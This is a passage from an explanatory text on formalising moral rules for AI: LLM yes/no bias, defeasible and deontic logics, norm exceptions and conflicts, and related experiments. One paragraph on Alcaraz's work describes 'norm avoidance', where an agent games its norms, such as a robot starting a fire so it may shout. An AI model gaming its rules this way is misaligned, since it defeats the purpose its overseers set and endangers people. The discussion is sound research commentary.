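In this experiment, though, "no" always meant doing nothing. A model that simply tends to answer "no" would get the same score as one that tends to choose omissions. Similarly, the small models that rejected both "should" and "should not" may have processed the "not" correctly but been biased towards the word "disagree".

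*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these explanations with 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Huang asked whether a model approved of an action or opposed it, varied the order of the answers, and in some trials replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B.

On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no". Of this, −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from its position on the page. With neutral labels, the model had almost no preference for a negative verdict. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning looked balanced on yes-no answers, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer. Every model Huang tested had at least one bias of this kind, and newer models were not consistently better.

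Huang also had the models answer in free text, and used a separate model to record the chosen action. These choices mostly agreed with the models' numerical ratings of each action, with a median correlation of 0.87.

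## Why do exceptions and context defeat simple rules?

Take the made-up rule "It's bad to speak loudly in a library". In simplified form, it looks like this:

`speak-loudly(E) ∧ :location(E, L) ∧ library(L) → BAD(E)`

For the situation "speaking loudly in a library", the facts are `speak-loudly(s)`, `:location(s, b)` and `library(b)`, and a prover derives `BAD(s)`. Now suppose the library is on fire and the speaker is warning people. The facts now include `on-fire(b)`, but the verdict doesn't change:

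1. The proof of `BAD(s)` uses the rule and the first three facts.
2. The rule and those three facts are still available after someone adds `on-fire(b)`.
3. So the same proof still works, and the warning is bad.

First-order logic is monotonic, which means that if a conclusion follows from a set of statements, it also follows from any larger set that contains them. New facts can therefore add conclusions but never remove them.

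Adding a second rule, `on-fire(L) ∧ :location(E, L) → ¬BAD(E)`, doesn't help, because the prover can then derive that the warning is not bad (`¬BAD(s)`) but can still derive that it is bad (`BAD(s)`).

Soft unification doesn't help either. Adding a fact can give the prover more proofs to choose from but can't remove any, so the best score for `BAD(s)` can't fall.

### White dogs and stolen bikes

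Because of monotonicity, Chanin and Hunter's rule about being nice to dogs covers a white dog, but it also covers every other dog, including a rabid one.

Another made-up rule is "It's kind to give a child a bike". It should cover giving a child a white bike but probably not a stolen one. The rule doesn't mention the predicates `white` or `stolen`, so the prover derives GOOD for both gifts.

Merging nodes doesn't fix this, because averaging embeddings treats "stolen" exactly like "white". Merging can only add matches, so even if the average for "stolen bike" fell below the threshold for a match with "bike", the original graph would still match and the gift would still be GOOD.

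### How much everyday norms depend on context

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, give reasons to think that exceptions are much more common than library fires. Their dataset contains 155,000 norms, each with the circumstances in which it holds. A program could perhaps ignore exceptions if they were all as rare as fires.

For Social Chemistry 101, crowdworkers read a situation and wrote rules for it. Ziems and colleagues instead gave workers a setting and a behaviour, and asked for the circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. Workers described these circumstances by choosing constraints from menus, which covered people's roles and attributes, what else they were doing, and the surroundings. For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist or a patient checking in. The average norm has 2.6 constraints.

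Some of these exceptions don't follow from simpler norms. Ziems and colleagues point out that it's typically okay to drink soda while working, and okay for a waiter to drink soda, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A program with only the two general permissions would wrongly conclude that a waiter may drink soda on the job.

The menus were also incomplete, although they offered hundreds of roles and attributes. When workers wanted to specify what else a person was doing, they had to type their own answer 59% of the time, compared with 33% for personal attributes. Ziems and colleagues consider it intractable to list every possible constraint.

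NormBank can't show how often norms change with context in daily life, because its workers were asked to think of contexts that changed them. The entries are also noisy. Other people checked a sample and, by majority vote, judged only 55% of it fully correct. Some of the noise came from disagreement about facts. One worker wrote that honouring your ancestors is normal on Cambodian New Year, but another, who seemingly didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. The label "expected" is also ambiguous, since it covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, two meanings that Cialdini and his colleagues were careful to separate.

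For a 2020 dataset by Rudinger and colleagues, which draws partly on Social Chemistry 101, people wrote facts that would strengthen or weaken a given statement. For "It's rude to hang up on someone", a strengthener might be that the caller was in tears, and a weakener that the caller was a scammer. In a monotonic logic, once a verdict is proved, adding either kind of fact can't strengthen or overturn it.

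### When people accept rule-breaking

Psychologists have tested exceptions more directly by asking people when it is acceptable to break a familiar rule. *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2024) used 25 cases in which someone wants to jump a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security. An earlier version (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) reports that 407 people took part online and that the researchers kept the answers of 301 who passed an attention check. Participants said whether jumping the queue was OK in each case. They also estimated how it would affect the people involved, and what would happen if everyone in the same position did it.

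Approval varied by degrees, with no clean split between acceptable and unacceptable cases. The researchers considered whether a slightly longer rule, such as "no cutting in if you want the main service", could explain the answers, but it didn't fit the results. This rule would let a customer who has dropped a spoon ask for another, but make someone who wants a sandwich wait. *When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two of the cases. Of 86 people, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order first, and only 5% would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours go to the front. Both want the main service, so the longer rule would make both wait. Of the estimates participants made, their estimate of what would happen if everyone did the same was the most closely related to their verdicts.

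*When rules are over-ruled* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) describes a rich man who offers Hank money to damage a neighbour's property, in ways that range from painting the mailbox blue to demolishing the house. Each of 360 participants judged whether Hank could do each of ten kinds of damage for one offer, between $100 and $1 million. For some participants, the man instead threatened to kill Hank's son. Acceptance rose with the size of the offer and fell as the damage got worse. Only 3% thought Hank could break all the neighbour's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter to save his son.

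However, about 60% of the participants rejected every case they saw. The graded averages in the queueing study could also come from people who each have a sharp rule. If 40% of people allow something and 60% never do, the average is 40%, though nobody has a graded opinion. So the averages don't prove that individuals lack simple rules, but they do mean that no single list of exceptions would represent everyone, which is a problem for a program meant to record what "people" think.

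Jin and colleagues combined cases from both lines of research with a rule of their own, which banned "cannonballing" into the pool at a summer camp. In one version, the camp made the rule to stop the noise from distracting children in the art tent. When a child was being attacked by a bee and needed to get into the water quickly, 70% of participants accepted the jump. In another version, the rule was there to protect artwork from splashes. Only 32% made an exception for a small child who jumped quietly but still made a big splash. The participants had never met this rule, so they can't have memorised its exceptions. They presumably worked them out from the rule's purpose and what was at stake, neither of which appears in a formula like the one about the library.

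### Listing the exceptions

The obvious repair is to write the exception into the rule:

`speak-loudly(E) ∧ :location(E, L) ∧ library(L) ∧ ¬on-fire(L) → BAD(E)`

The rule no longer forbids the fire warning, but it now has the same problem as the rule about cutting hair without consent. People describing a noisy afternoon in a library don't mention that it isn't on fire, so the rule gives no verdict in the ordinary case. Each further exception adds another condition that must be proved before the rule applies.

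The timetable policy treats anything unproved as false, so an ordinary library counts as not on fire, and speaking loudly there is BAD. If someone adds `on-fire(b)`, the proof fails and the verdict no longer follows. The program's reasoning is now non-monotonic, as exceptions require, meaning that a new fact can remove an earlier conclusion.

But someone still has to think of every exception. Medical emergencies, children's story hours and readers who are hard of hearing would each need their own condition. NormBank's soda example suggests that combinations matter too, and 20 yes-or-no features can combine into over a million contexts.

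### "Unless" clauses

Exceptions can have exceptions of their own. Suppose that staff in the burning library are calling out directions to the exits. It's then better for everyone else to be quiet so that people can hear. English expresses this with "unless":

> Keep quiet in the library, unless there is a fire, in which case warn people aloud, unless staff are giving directions, in which case keep quiet.

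Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) translate rules of this shape into logic in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*. They call them SLEEC rules, after the initials in the title. In the method they build on, philosophers, lawyers and other experts draft the rules for a particular robot and revise them until they have removed the conflicts they find. The standard example is a care robot that should open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed. It should then refuse and explain why, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it should open them anyway.

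The first step is to decide what "unless" means. Troquard and colleagues translate "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which leaves open what happens if B is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" means that she attends if she isn't in Rome. The sentence also suggests that she doesn't attend if she is in Rome, but they don't treat this as part of its meaning, because a speaker could add "though if she's in Rome, she may join remotely" without self-contradiction. If the rule continues with "in which case C", the translation also includes "if B, then C".

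Let `l` mean that someone is in the library, `f` that there is a fire and `d` that staff are giving directions. Let `q` be the obligation to keep quiet and `w` the obligation to warn people. The library rule then becomes three ordinary rules:

- `l ∧ ¬f → q`
- `l ∧ f ∧ ¬d → w`
- `l ∧ f ∧ d → q`

Each line repeats the conditions above it, so the translation grows with the square of the number of exceptions. A rule with 100 exceptions would have 101 lines and over 5,000 conditions. Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether an obligation follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. This is true even if each condition and obligation is a single statement or its negation. There is a fast method if every condition is a negated statement and no obligation is negated. For a few dozen rules, the worst case probably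 doesn't matter much, because ordinary solvers handle problems of that size well.

Missing facts are a more practical concern. Troquard and colleagues write the curtain rule in classical logic and in the programming languages Prolog and Answer Set Programming, and the versions can give different results. Suppose the robot knows that the user has asked it to open the curtains, but its sensors haven't reported whether the user is dressed. In classical logic, it follows neither that the robot must open the curtains nor that it must refuse. The other two versions treat an unproved fact as false, so the robot would assume the user is undressed and refuse. Whoever writes the rule has to decide which facts are safe to assume when nobody mentions them. It's sensible to assume that there is no fire, but less clear that the robot should assume someone is undressed.

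The chain of "unless" clauses is also hard to extend, because each exception applies only inside the one before it. Suppose a reader collapses and a friend shouts for help. Adding "unless someone has collapsed" to the end of the library rule wouldn't work, since the program would consider it only if there were also a fire and staff giving directions. A separate rule that requires the friend to shout would clash with `l ∧ ¬f → q`, which still requires quiet. The rule's author would have to rewrite the first exception. So SLEEC rules work only if someone foresees the exceptions, the right response to each, and how they are nested.

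### Default rules

A defeasible rule holds by default but gives way to an exception or a stronger rule. The philosopher John Horty developed an account of moral reasoning based on such rules in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012). *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) summarises his theory as a set of facts, a set of defaults, and an ordering that gives some defaults priority over others. The default "if A, then B" means that A is a reason for B, but B need not follow whenever A is true.

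For the library, two defaults are enough to start with:

- δ₁: if someone speaks loudly in a library, that is bad.
- δ₂: if the library is on fire, speaking loudly there is not bad.

δ₂ has priority, written δ₁ < δ₂. The facts trigger a default if they make its "if" part true. A triggered default is defeated if another triggered default has priority over it and supports the opposite conclusion. On an ordinary day, the facts trigger only δ₁, so speaking loudly is bad. In a fire, they trigger both, δ₂ defeats δ₁, and the old verdict goes away. Nobody has to prove that an ordinary library isn't on fire, because δ₁ doesn't mention fires.

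A set of defaults is also easier to extend than a chain of "unless" clauses. Adding δ₃, "if staff are giving directions, speaking loudly is bad", and giving it priority over δ₂ leaves the first two defaults unchanged. A default about medical emergencies could be added the same way, without nesting it inside the one about fires.

These are the verdicts if nobody has thought of medical emergencies:

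| Speaking loudly in a library | Original rule | Listed exception, first-order logic | Listed exception, unproved means false | Defaults δ₁ and δ₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on an ordinary day | BAD | no verdict | BAD | BAD |
| when it is on fire | BAD | no verdict | no verdict | ¬BAD |
| when a reader has collapsed | BAD | no verdict | BAD | BAD |

Defaults give the best results in the first two rows, but they still classify the friend's shout for help as unacceptable. Whoever writes the defaults has to foresee each consideration that could matter and how it ranks against the others. This is less work than foreseeing every combination, though some combinations still need their own default. The waiter's soda needs one because neither being a waiter nor being at work is enough on its own to make the drink unacceptable.

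### Adding reasons after a mistake

Jahn and colleagues propose an architecture for AI agents, called GRACE, that relies partly on correcting mistakes rather than foreseeing them. One module uses Horty-style defaults to work out which types of action are permissible. A second module, which can be almost any AI agent, picks the most useful action of those types. A third blocks the action if it isn't of a permissible type. An outside adviser, such as a human overseer or a committee, watches the results. If the agent gets something wrong, the adviser specifies what it should have done and why, and the first module adds this as a new default.

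The researchers illustrate this with a hypothetical AI therapist that by default protects private data and follows the patient's expressed wishes. A patient writes, "I'm going to the park and will hurt myself." The patient's location is private, so the program may not reveal it and does nothing. The adviser objects that it should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The program then adds a default to report foreseeable harm and gives it priority over every default that the facts triggered, which in this case means the one about privacy.

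If the patient then adds "please do not intervene", the wish conflicts with the risk of harm, and no priority ranks one above the other. The program may either intervene or not, and the second module, which has no moral rules of its own, selects the action.

GRACE improves on a fixed list because nobody has to imagine every failure in advance. But the correction comes only after the harm, so in the library example, the program would learn that a fire is an exception only after it had kept quiet during one.

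The adviser also has to describe the reason at the right level of generality. If the adviser gives "fire" as the reason for shouting, the program will make the same mistake when a reader collapses, whereas "danger to life" covers both cases. A reason can also be too broad. Taken literally, the therapist's new default puts any foreseeable harm, however minor, above privacy. Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations, but their reliability and the use of advice from real overseers have yet to be tested.

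Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, represents exceptions as arguments that attack a norm. The fire would attack the norm of quiet, and the staff's directions would attack the argument from the fire, restoring the norm. Alcaraz concedes that finding such arguments by hand may be hard, and proposes an algorithm to extract them automatically. Alcaraz also identifies a risk in any system of exceptions, norm avoidance, in which an agent learns to game its norms. For example, a robot that may shout only during a fire could start a fire so that it is allowed to shout.

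### Could anyone finish the list?

Philosophers have argued about whether more effort could solve the problem of exceptions. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car is clearly a vehicle, but roller skates and toy cars are doubtful cases. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture and gave two reasons why lawmakers can't remove it. They can't foresee every combination of facts, and their aims are partly unsettled. For example, they may not have decided how much quiet they would give up for a child's fun until someone brings an electric toy car to the park.

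Awad and colleagues use the same rule to show that a plain reading can go wrong in both directions. It might keep out ambulances and wheelchairs, which everyone would allow, and let in drones, which could be as disruptive as cars. Soft unification would decide these cases by how similar the words are to "vehicle". But an ambulance is a very clear example of a vehicle, so no threshold that keeps out cars is likely to let it in. The reason to admit it lies in the rule's purpose and the patient's need.

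John McDowell made the stronger claim, in the essay "Virtue and Reason" (1979), that however carefully people turn their idea of good conduct into rules, applying those rules mechanically will sometimes seem wrong even to them. On this view, a good person perceives what matters in a situation, and no set of rules can fully capture that ability. McDowell drew on Wittgenstein's point that even continuing a number series correctly depends on a shared sense of what counts as going on in the same way. This undermines the assumption that consistent judgement must come from a rule that someone could write down, though it doesn't prove that every attempt to write one must fail.

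Generalists, who think morality rests on general principles, have a good reply. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000) pointed out that people learn words such as "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. People could hardly do this if the cases had no pattern in common, and a principle could in theory describe that pattern.

The experiments on rule-breaking give this some support. Levine and colleagues explain many of their participants' answers by the principle that breaking a rule is acceptable if the people affected would agree to it. This would handle the library fire without anyone having listed fires as an exception, since readers would obviously agree to a noisy warning, and it would handle the collapsed reader too. But a program would have to predict what people would agree to, which takes much more knowledge than checking whether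 a condition is met. The generalists' argument also shows at most that a pattern exists, and the pattern might be too long to write down, or recognisable only to someone who already has good moral judgement.

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, argued that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one context can count against it in another. That everyone will hear you is normally a reason not to speak in a library, but in a fire it's a reason to speak. In the fire, being heard is the purpose of speaking, not a drawback that the danger outweighs. Dancy concluded that moral thought doesn't depend on general principles.

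Horty's formal answer is that fixed defaults can produce this reversal. It needs a further kind of default, which takes another one out of consideration altogether:

- δ₁: if everyone will hear, that is a reason against speaking.
- δ₂: if everyone will hear and there is a fire, that is a reason for speaking.
- δ₃: if there is a fire, disregard δ₁.

On an ordinary day, being heard counts against speaking. In a fire, δ₃ removes δ₁ and leaves only δ₂, and being heard then counts in favor of speaking. The same three defaults produce both results, so even if Dancy is right that reasons can change direction, it doesn't follow that there are no general principles behind them.

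Horty shows that such a set of defaults is possible, but leaves open whether a finite set could cover all of morality. Whoever writes δ₃ must already know that a fire changes the significance of being heard. Dancy could also object to δ₂ by arguing that the fire isn't part of the reason for speaking and only allows the warning's audibility to count in favour of speaking.

Jahn and colleagues assume that reasons are mostly stable. They argue that harm, for instance, counts against an action in transport as much as in therapy, and that new contexts add exceptions without undermining existing reasons. This assumption fits harm well but is harder to apply to being heard. As they describe it, the adviser's feedback adds defaults and priorities but doesn't remove reasons. GRACE could therefore learn to classify the warning in the library as acceptable, but its explanation would still list the noise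 as a reason against it.

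## What happens when norms conflict or have been broken?

Nina's father has knitted her a jumper. She thinks it's hideous, but she tells him it's lovely, to protect his feelings. Two made-up rules of thumb cover what she did, "It's wrong to lie" and "It's good to protect the feelings of people you love". In simplified form, they look like this:

- `lie(L) → BAD(L)`
- `protect-feelings(L) → GOOD(L)`

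If `s` is what Nina said, the facts are `lie(s)` and `protect-feelings(s)`. A prover can derive both `BAD(s)` and `GOOD(s)`.

In Chanin and Hunter's format, judging the lie both GOOD and BAD isn't a contradiction, because no rule connects the two. The double verdict is fairly sensible, since the lie is both kind and dishonest, but it doesn't help Nina decide whether to tell it.

Now suppose the first rule had been "You shouldn't lie", which ends in ¬GOOD. The verdicts become `GOOD(s)` and `¬GOOD(s)`, which do contradict each other. The same thing happens if someone keeps the original wording and adds the plausible rule that nothing good is bad:

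| Rules about lying | Verdicts on Nina's lie | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "It's wrong to lie" | GOOD, BAD | Consistent |
| "You shouldn't lie" | GOOD, ¬GOOD | Contradiction |
| "It's wrong to lie", plus `GOOD(X) → ¬BAD(X)` | GOOD, BAD, ¬BAD | Contradiction |

As with the gift that counted as both big and small, a contradiction makes every verdict provable. Here, for example, is a proof that kicking a dog (`k`) is good:

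1. `GOOD(s)` is true, so "`GOOD(s)` or `GOOD(k)`" is also true, because an "or" statement needs only one true part.
2. `¬GOOD(s)` is true as well, which rules out the first part.
3. Therefore `GOOD(k)`.

A prover that works backwards from its query, as in the proof about the cousin, would probably never find this argument. It would return both GOOD and ¬GOOD for the lie and no verdict on the dog, but the program would then depend on its prover missing valid proofs.

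Chanin and Hunter tested one rule at a time, so they did not run into these problems, but their program has no step for comparing verdicts. It could choose the verdict whose proof has the highest similarity score, but that score measures how well the words match. If someone described the lie as a "fib", the verdict against it would score lower just because "fib" is a worse match for "lie".

### Ross's prima facie duties

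In *The Right and the Good* (1930), the philosopher W. D. Ross explained how both of Nina's rules could be right. He called considerations like these prima facie duties. Keeping a promise is a prima facie duty because it would be an actual duty if nothing else morally important counted against it. A person's actual duty depends on everything morally important in the situation. Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie", which suggests a first impression that may turn out to be false. He meant that the promise really does count, even when something else counts for more.

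Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, but you could prevent a serious accident by breaking the promise. Ross thought you should break it. A utilitarian would agree, because preventing the accident does more good. But Ross argued that if keeping a promise and helping a stranger would do equal amounts of good, you should keep the promise, so the promise must have some weight of its own.

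Ross's list of prima facie duties, which he didn't claim was complete, covers keeping promises, making up for past wrongs, returning favours, justice, doing good to others, improving yourself and not injuring people. He treated lying as breaking a promise, because he thought that entering a conversation involves an implicit promise to tell the truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010), he also considered a lie an injury to the person deceived.

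A program could follow Ross by replacing BAD with "counts against" and GOOD with "counts in favour". Nina's lie could then have both labels without contradiction, even if the rule were "You shouldn't lie". The program would still need a way to reach an overall verdict, and the simplest is a priority order between the rules. With default rules of the kind Horty developed, the lie is acceptable if the rule about feelings has priority, because it defeats the rule about lying, but Nina should have told the truth if the rule about lying has priority.

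A fixed order gives bad results whichever rule comes first, though. If the rule against lying always wins, nobody may lie to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding. Kant accepted this conclusion, but Ross rejected it. If protecting feelings always wins, Nina may also lie to her father about crashing his car.

Ross's own ranking was looser. He thought keeping promises normally comes before doing good, unless the promise is fairly trivial and the good very great. He also considered the duty not to injure people stricter than the duty to help them. On this view, Nina should probably tell the truth unless it would upset her father a lot. But she could reply that calling his jumper hideous would injure him, so the stricter duty would apply. Even an agreed ranking therefore doesn't settle the case until someone decides which duties are involved.

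### Where do the priorities come from?

Ross held that when duties conflict, you should study the situation as fully as you can until you form an opinion, which is never more than an opinion, about which duty matters most. According to *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011), he denied that there is an algorithm for this.

He anticipated the objection that his theory gives people no principle for resolving conflicts. He replied that his main rivals, who thought the only duty was to produce as much good as possible, had the same problem, because they counted both knowledge and pleasure as good but had no principle for comparing them. This is a fair reply to a rival philosopher, but it doesn't help a programmer, who still needs a source for the priorities.

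Social Chemistry 101 has two labels that could be used to weigh conflicting rules, but neither is a reliable measure. One is the worker's estimate of how many people agree with a rule, which doesn't show how important the rule is. Almost everyone may agree that it's rude to chew with your mouth open, but that rule shouldn't outrank a more controversial duty to report a violent relative. The other label distinguishes "very bad" from "bad", which is closer to what Ross meant by weight. But workers gave that label to the rule as a whole, so a lie about a jumper and a lie about a car crash would get the same weight.

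Asking people to compare the rules directly isn't feasible either. The 260,000 distinct rules form about 34 billion pairs, and many of those pairs would need different answers in different situations. It is more realistic to rank a few broad kinds of duty, as Ross did, or to add priorities as conflicts come up, as the adviser in Jahn and colleagues' system does. Both options still require someone to make moral judgements about what takes priority.

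### A logic of obligation

GOOD and BAD label acts, but many norms are about what people must or may do. Deontic logic has operators for this. `O p` means that it is obligatory that p, and the other operators can be defined from it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) explains:

- `P p`, "it is permitted that p", is short for `¬O¬p`. You may do something if you have no obligation not to do it.
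- `F p`, "it is forbidden that p", is short for `O¬p`.

Logicians call obligation and permission duals because each can be defined from the other using negation. If p is "you lend your car", then "you don't have to lend your car" is `¬O p` and "you must not lend your car" is `O¬p`.

The most widely studied system, Standard Deontic Logic, adds two main axioms to ordinary logic:

- `O(p → q) → (O p → O q)`. If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p is obligatory, then so is q.
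- `O p → P p`. Whatever is obligatory is permitted. This is equivalent to saying that p and ¬p are never both obligatory.

It also has a rule that every logical truth is obligatory, mostly for technical convenience. It doesn't have the axiom `O p → p`, because people don't always do what they should.

Logicians explain the operators with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. Some of these worlds are acceptable, meaning that everyone in them does what they ought to. `O p` is true if p is true in every acceptable world, and `P p` is true if p is true in at least one acceptable world. The axiom `O p → P p` then follows from the assumption that at least one world is acceptable.

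The axiom that `O p` and `O¬p` can't both be true suits final verdicts but not prima facie duties. Suppose you carelessly promise one friend that you will go to a party and another that you won't. If both promises create obligations, then `O p` and `O¬p` are both true.

Dropping the axiom isn't enough to solve the problem, because the rest of the system still makes everything obligatory:

1. `O p` and `O¬p` together imply `O(p ∧ ¬p)`, an obligation both to go and not to go.
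2. Anything follows from `p ∧ ¬p`, and in this logic, whatever follows from something obligatory is also obligatory.
3. Therefore `O q`, where q could be "you kick a dog".

Some weaker logics avoid this conclusion by blocking one of the steps, but they block harmless inferences too. Suppose you must also visit Tom, and if you visit him you must give him a letter. In these logics, it no longer follows that you must give Tom the letter, even though he has nothing to do with the party. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more promising approach, adaptive logics, which suspend a principle only for the obligations that actually conflict.

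### Chisholm's puzzle

Some norms apply only after someone has broken another norm. If you hurt a friend, you should apologise, and if you return a library book late, you should pay the fine. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In 1963, the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed that Standard Deontic Logic can't represent them properly.

His example is about a man who ought to help his neighbours. Let g mean that he goes to help them, and t that he tells them he is coming:

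1. He ought to go: `O g`.
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: `O(g → t)`.
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: `¬g → O¬t`.
4. He doesn't go: `¬g`.

There is nothing strange about this situation, but the formulas contradict each other:

- By the first axiom, premise 2 implies `O g → O t`. Together with premise 1, this gives `O t`, so he ought to tell them he is coming.
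- Premises 3 and 4 give `O¬t`, so he ought not to tell them.
- By the second axiom, `O t` and `O¬t` can't both be true.

The formulas for premises 2 and 3 have different shapes. Making them match removes the contradiction, but it also makes one of them follow from another premise, and none of the four English sentences follows from the others. If premise 3 becomes `O(¬g → ¬t)`, it follows from premise 1 alone. He goes in every acceptable world, so any statement that begins "if he doesn't go" is trivially true there. The same reasoning would prove that if he doesn't go, he should tell them he's coming. If premise 2 becomes `g → O t`, it follows from premise 4, because an "if-then" statement with a false condition counts as true.

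The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* discusses a similar case. You promise to help a friend on Friday but don't, so you ought to apologise on Saturday. Even without the axiom against conflicts, it follows that you ought both to keep the promise and to apologise for not keeping it. Logicians call this the pragmatic oddity.

A priority order that lets the rule for broken promises defeat the original rule doesn't solve Chisholm's puzzle, because breaking a duty is different from having it overridden. If you miss lunch with a friend because you are rushing a choking child to hospital, your duty to the child overrides your promise. But if you just can't be bothered to go, the promise still applies and you have broken it. A program that treated both cases as exceptions would excuse you even when you couldn't be bothered.

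Chanin and Hunter's format is too limited for the puzzle to arise. It evaluates only acts that appear in the situation text, so it could classify an apology as good but couldn't show that someone who has hurt a friend and said nothing ought to apologise.

### Ranking worlds from best to worst

The usual repair adds an operator for conditional obligation. `O(q | p)` means that if p is true, q ought to be true. Logicians rank worlds from best to worst instead of dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. `O(q | p)` is true if q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. An ordinary obligation, `O q`, is true if q is true in the best worlds overall.

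For Chisholm's example, we could rank four kinds of world like this:

| Rank | Does he go? | Does he tell them he's coming? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | No |
| 4 (worst) | No | Yes |

All the premises are now true together. He goes in the best world, so `O g` is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them, so `O(t | g)` is true. In the best world where he doesn't go, he doesn't tell them, so `O(¬t | ¬g)` is true. He doesn't actually go, which means only that the real world has rank 3 or 4.

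The premises are also independent again. For example, swapping ranks 3 and 4 makes premise 3 false but leaves the others true. The ranking can represent exceptions too, since the best worlds where you're in a library can be quiet while the best worlds where you're in a burning library are noisy.

The drawback is that a conditional obligation no longer leads to an ordinary one when its condition is true. From "if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them" and "he doesn't go", it doesn't follow that he ought not to tell them. Instead, the ordinary obligation `O t` holds, because he tells them in the best world. A program that based its advice on this obligation would recommend that he announce a visit he isn't going to make.

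One response is to derive the ordinary obligation only when the condition is settled. Once the last train has left and the man can no longer reach his neighbours, he ought not to tell them he's coming. This seems right, but the program now needs a way to determine when it's too late to fulfil a duty, which depends on train times and many other facts.

Other logicians derive the obligation whenever the condition is true, even if the person could still prevent it. James Forrester's 1984 example shows the danger. It assumes that if Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. If he is going to kill her, though he could still stop, it follows that he ought to kill her gently, even though he shouldn't kill her at all.

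The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones distinguish ideal obligations from actual ones. In the case of the broken promise, you ideally ought to keep the promise and not apologise, but you actually ought to apologise. These obligations don't contradict each other because the logic has a different operator for each kind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that, in this logic, the actual obligation to apologise can arise as soon as you decide to break the promise, even if you could still change your mind. You could then escape an obligation too easily by deciding not to fulfil it.

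### Four logics in practice

In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026) tested whether the choice of logic makes a practical difference. They wrote or adapted 103 cases, each with premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. Two other premises are that you should respect people's autonomy and that promoting their wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that you ought to give the treatment.

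A language model worked on each case together with Isabelle, a program for writing and checking proofs:

1. The language model translated the premises, explanation and conclusion into one of four logics and sketched a proof.
2. The system checked that the formulas were well formed and that the premises and explanation didn't contradict each other.
3. Isabelle tried to prove the conclusion.
4. If the proof failed, the language model received the step that had failed and revised the explanation. It could do this up to three times.

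The researchers ran every case with GPT-4o and with a DeepSeek model, both from 2024. These are the shares of cases that ended with a proof:

| Logic | How it represents obligation | GPT-4o | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | With ordinary predicates and added rules | 39.81% | 42.72% |
| KD | With the operators of Standard Deontic Logic | 77.67% | 76.70% |
| DDLE | As conditional obligation, with ranked worlds | 51.46% | 60.19% |
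| DDL_CJ | With Carmo and Jones's ideal and actual obligations | 74.76% | 61.17% |

KD, the simplest of the three deontic logics, did best with both models. It also needed the fewest repairs, averaging 0.60 rounds with GPT-4o and 0.43 with DeepSeek, compared with 0.83 and 0.91 for first-order logic. Successful proofs took about a minute in KD and over 100 seconds in first-order logic. The more complex logics were harder for the models to write. With DeepSeek, 19.4% of DDL_CJ cases had syntax errors, compared with 3.9% for first-order logic.

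Most of KD's lead over first-order logic came from the 47 cases about medical ethics. With GPT-4o, KD produced 39 more proofs than first-order logic overall. Medical ethics accounted for 30 of these, with KD producing 36 proofs and first-order logic six. DDL_CJ did slightly better than KD in medical ethics, with 39 proofs.

First-order logic did best on the commonsense cases, producing proofs for eight out of ten with GPT-4o and nine with DeepSeek, compared with five and seven for KD. Ten cases are too few to show much, and they test only whether the system can recognise that two expressions mean the same thing, such as "Killing is wrong" and "One shall not kill". So the result doesn't mean that first-order logic is better for everyday norms in general.

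Part of KD's lead may also come from its simpler encoding of actions rather than its obligation operator. In the KD version, the language model represented a whole action with one letter, so "You must stop the car" became `O p`. In first-order logic, it had to break each sentence into events and participants, which leaves more pieces that can fail to match. The single letter makes proofs easier, but this version of KD has no variables, so it can't express a rule about hanging up on anyone at all.

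The high score also doesn't show that KD can handle broken norms. KD is essentially Standard Deontic Logic, so Chisholm's four premises still produce a contradiction in it. Farjami and colleagues include cases about conditional obligation, but none of their categories specifically covers what to do after breaking a duty.

Success in this experiment means Isabelle verified an explanation, not that the conclusion was morally correct. The researchers supplied the conclusions and explicitly make no claim about how anyone should judge the cases. The language model had to repair the explanation until the conclusion followed from it.

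In the case of the feverish patient, only DDL_CJ led to a proof. The two reasons became conditional obligations, to treat the patient if treatment would save their life and not to treat them if they refused. To resolve the conflict, GPT-4o added a statement that the obligation to treat takes precedence when a refusal isn't autonomous. Formally, this became another conditional obligation, to treat the patient if the refusal isn't autonomous, and the conclusion followed.

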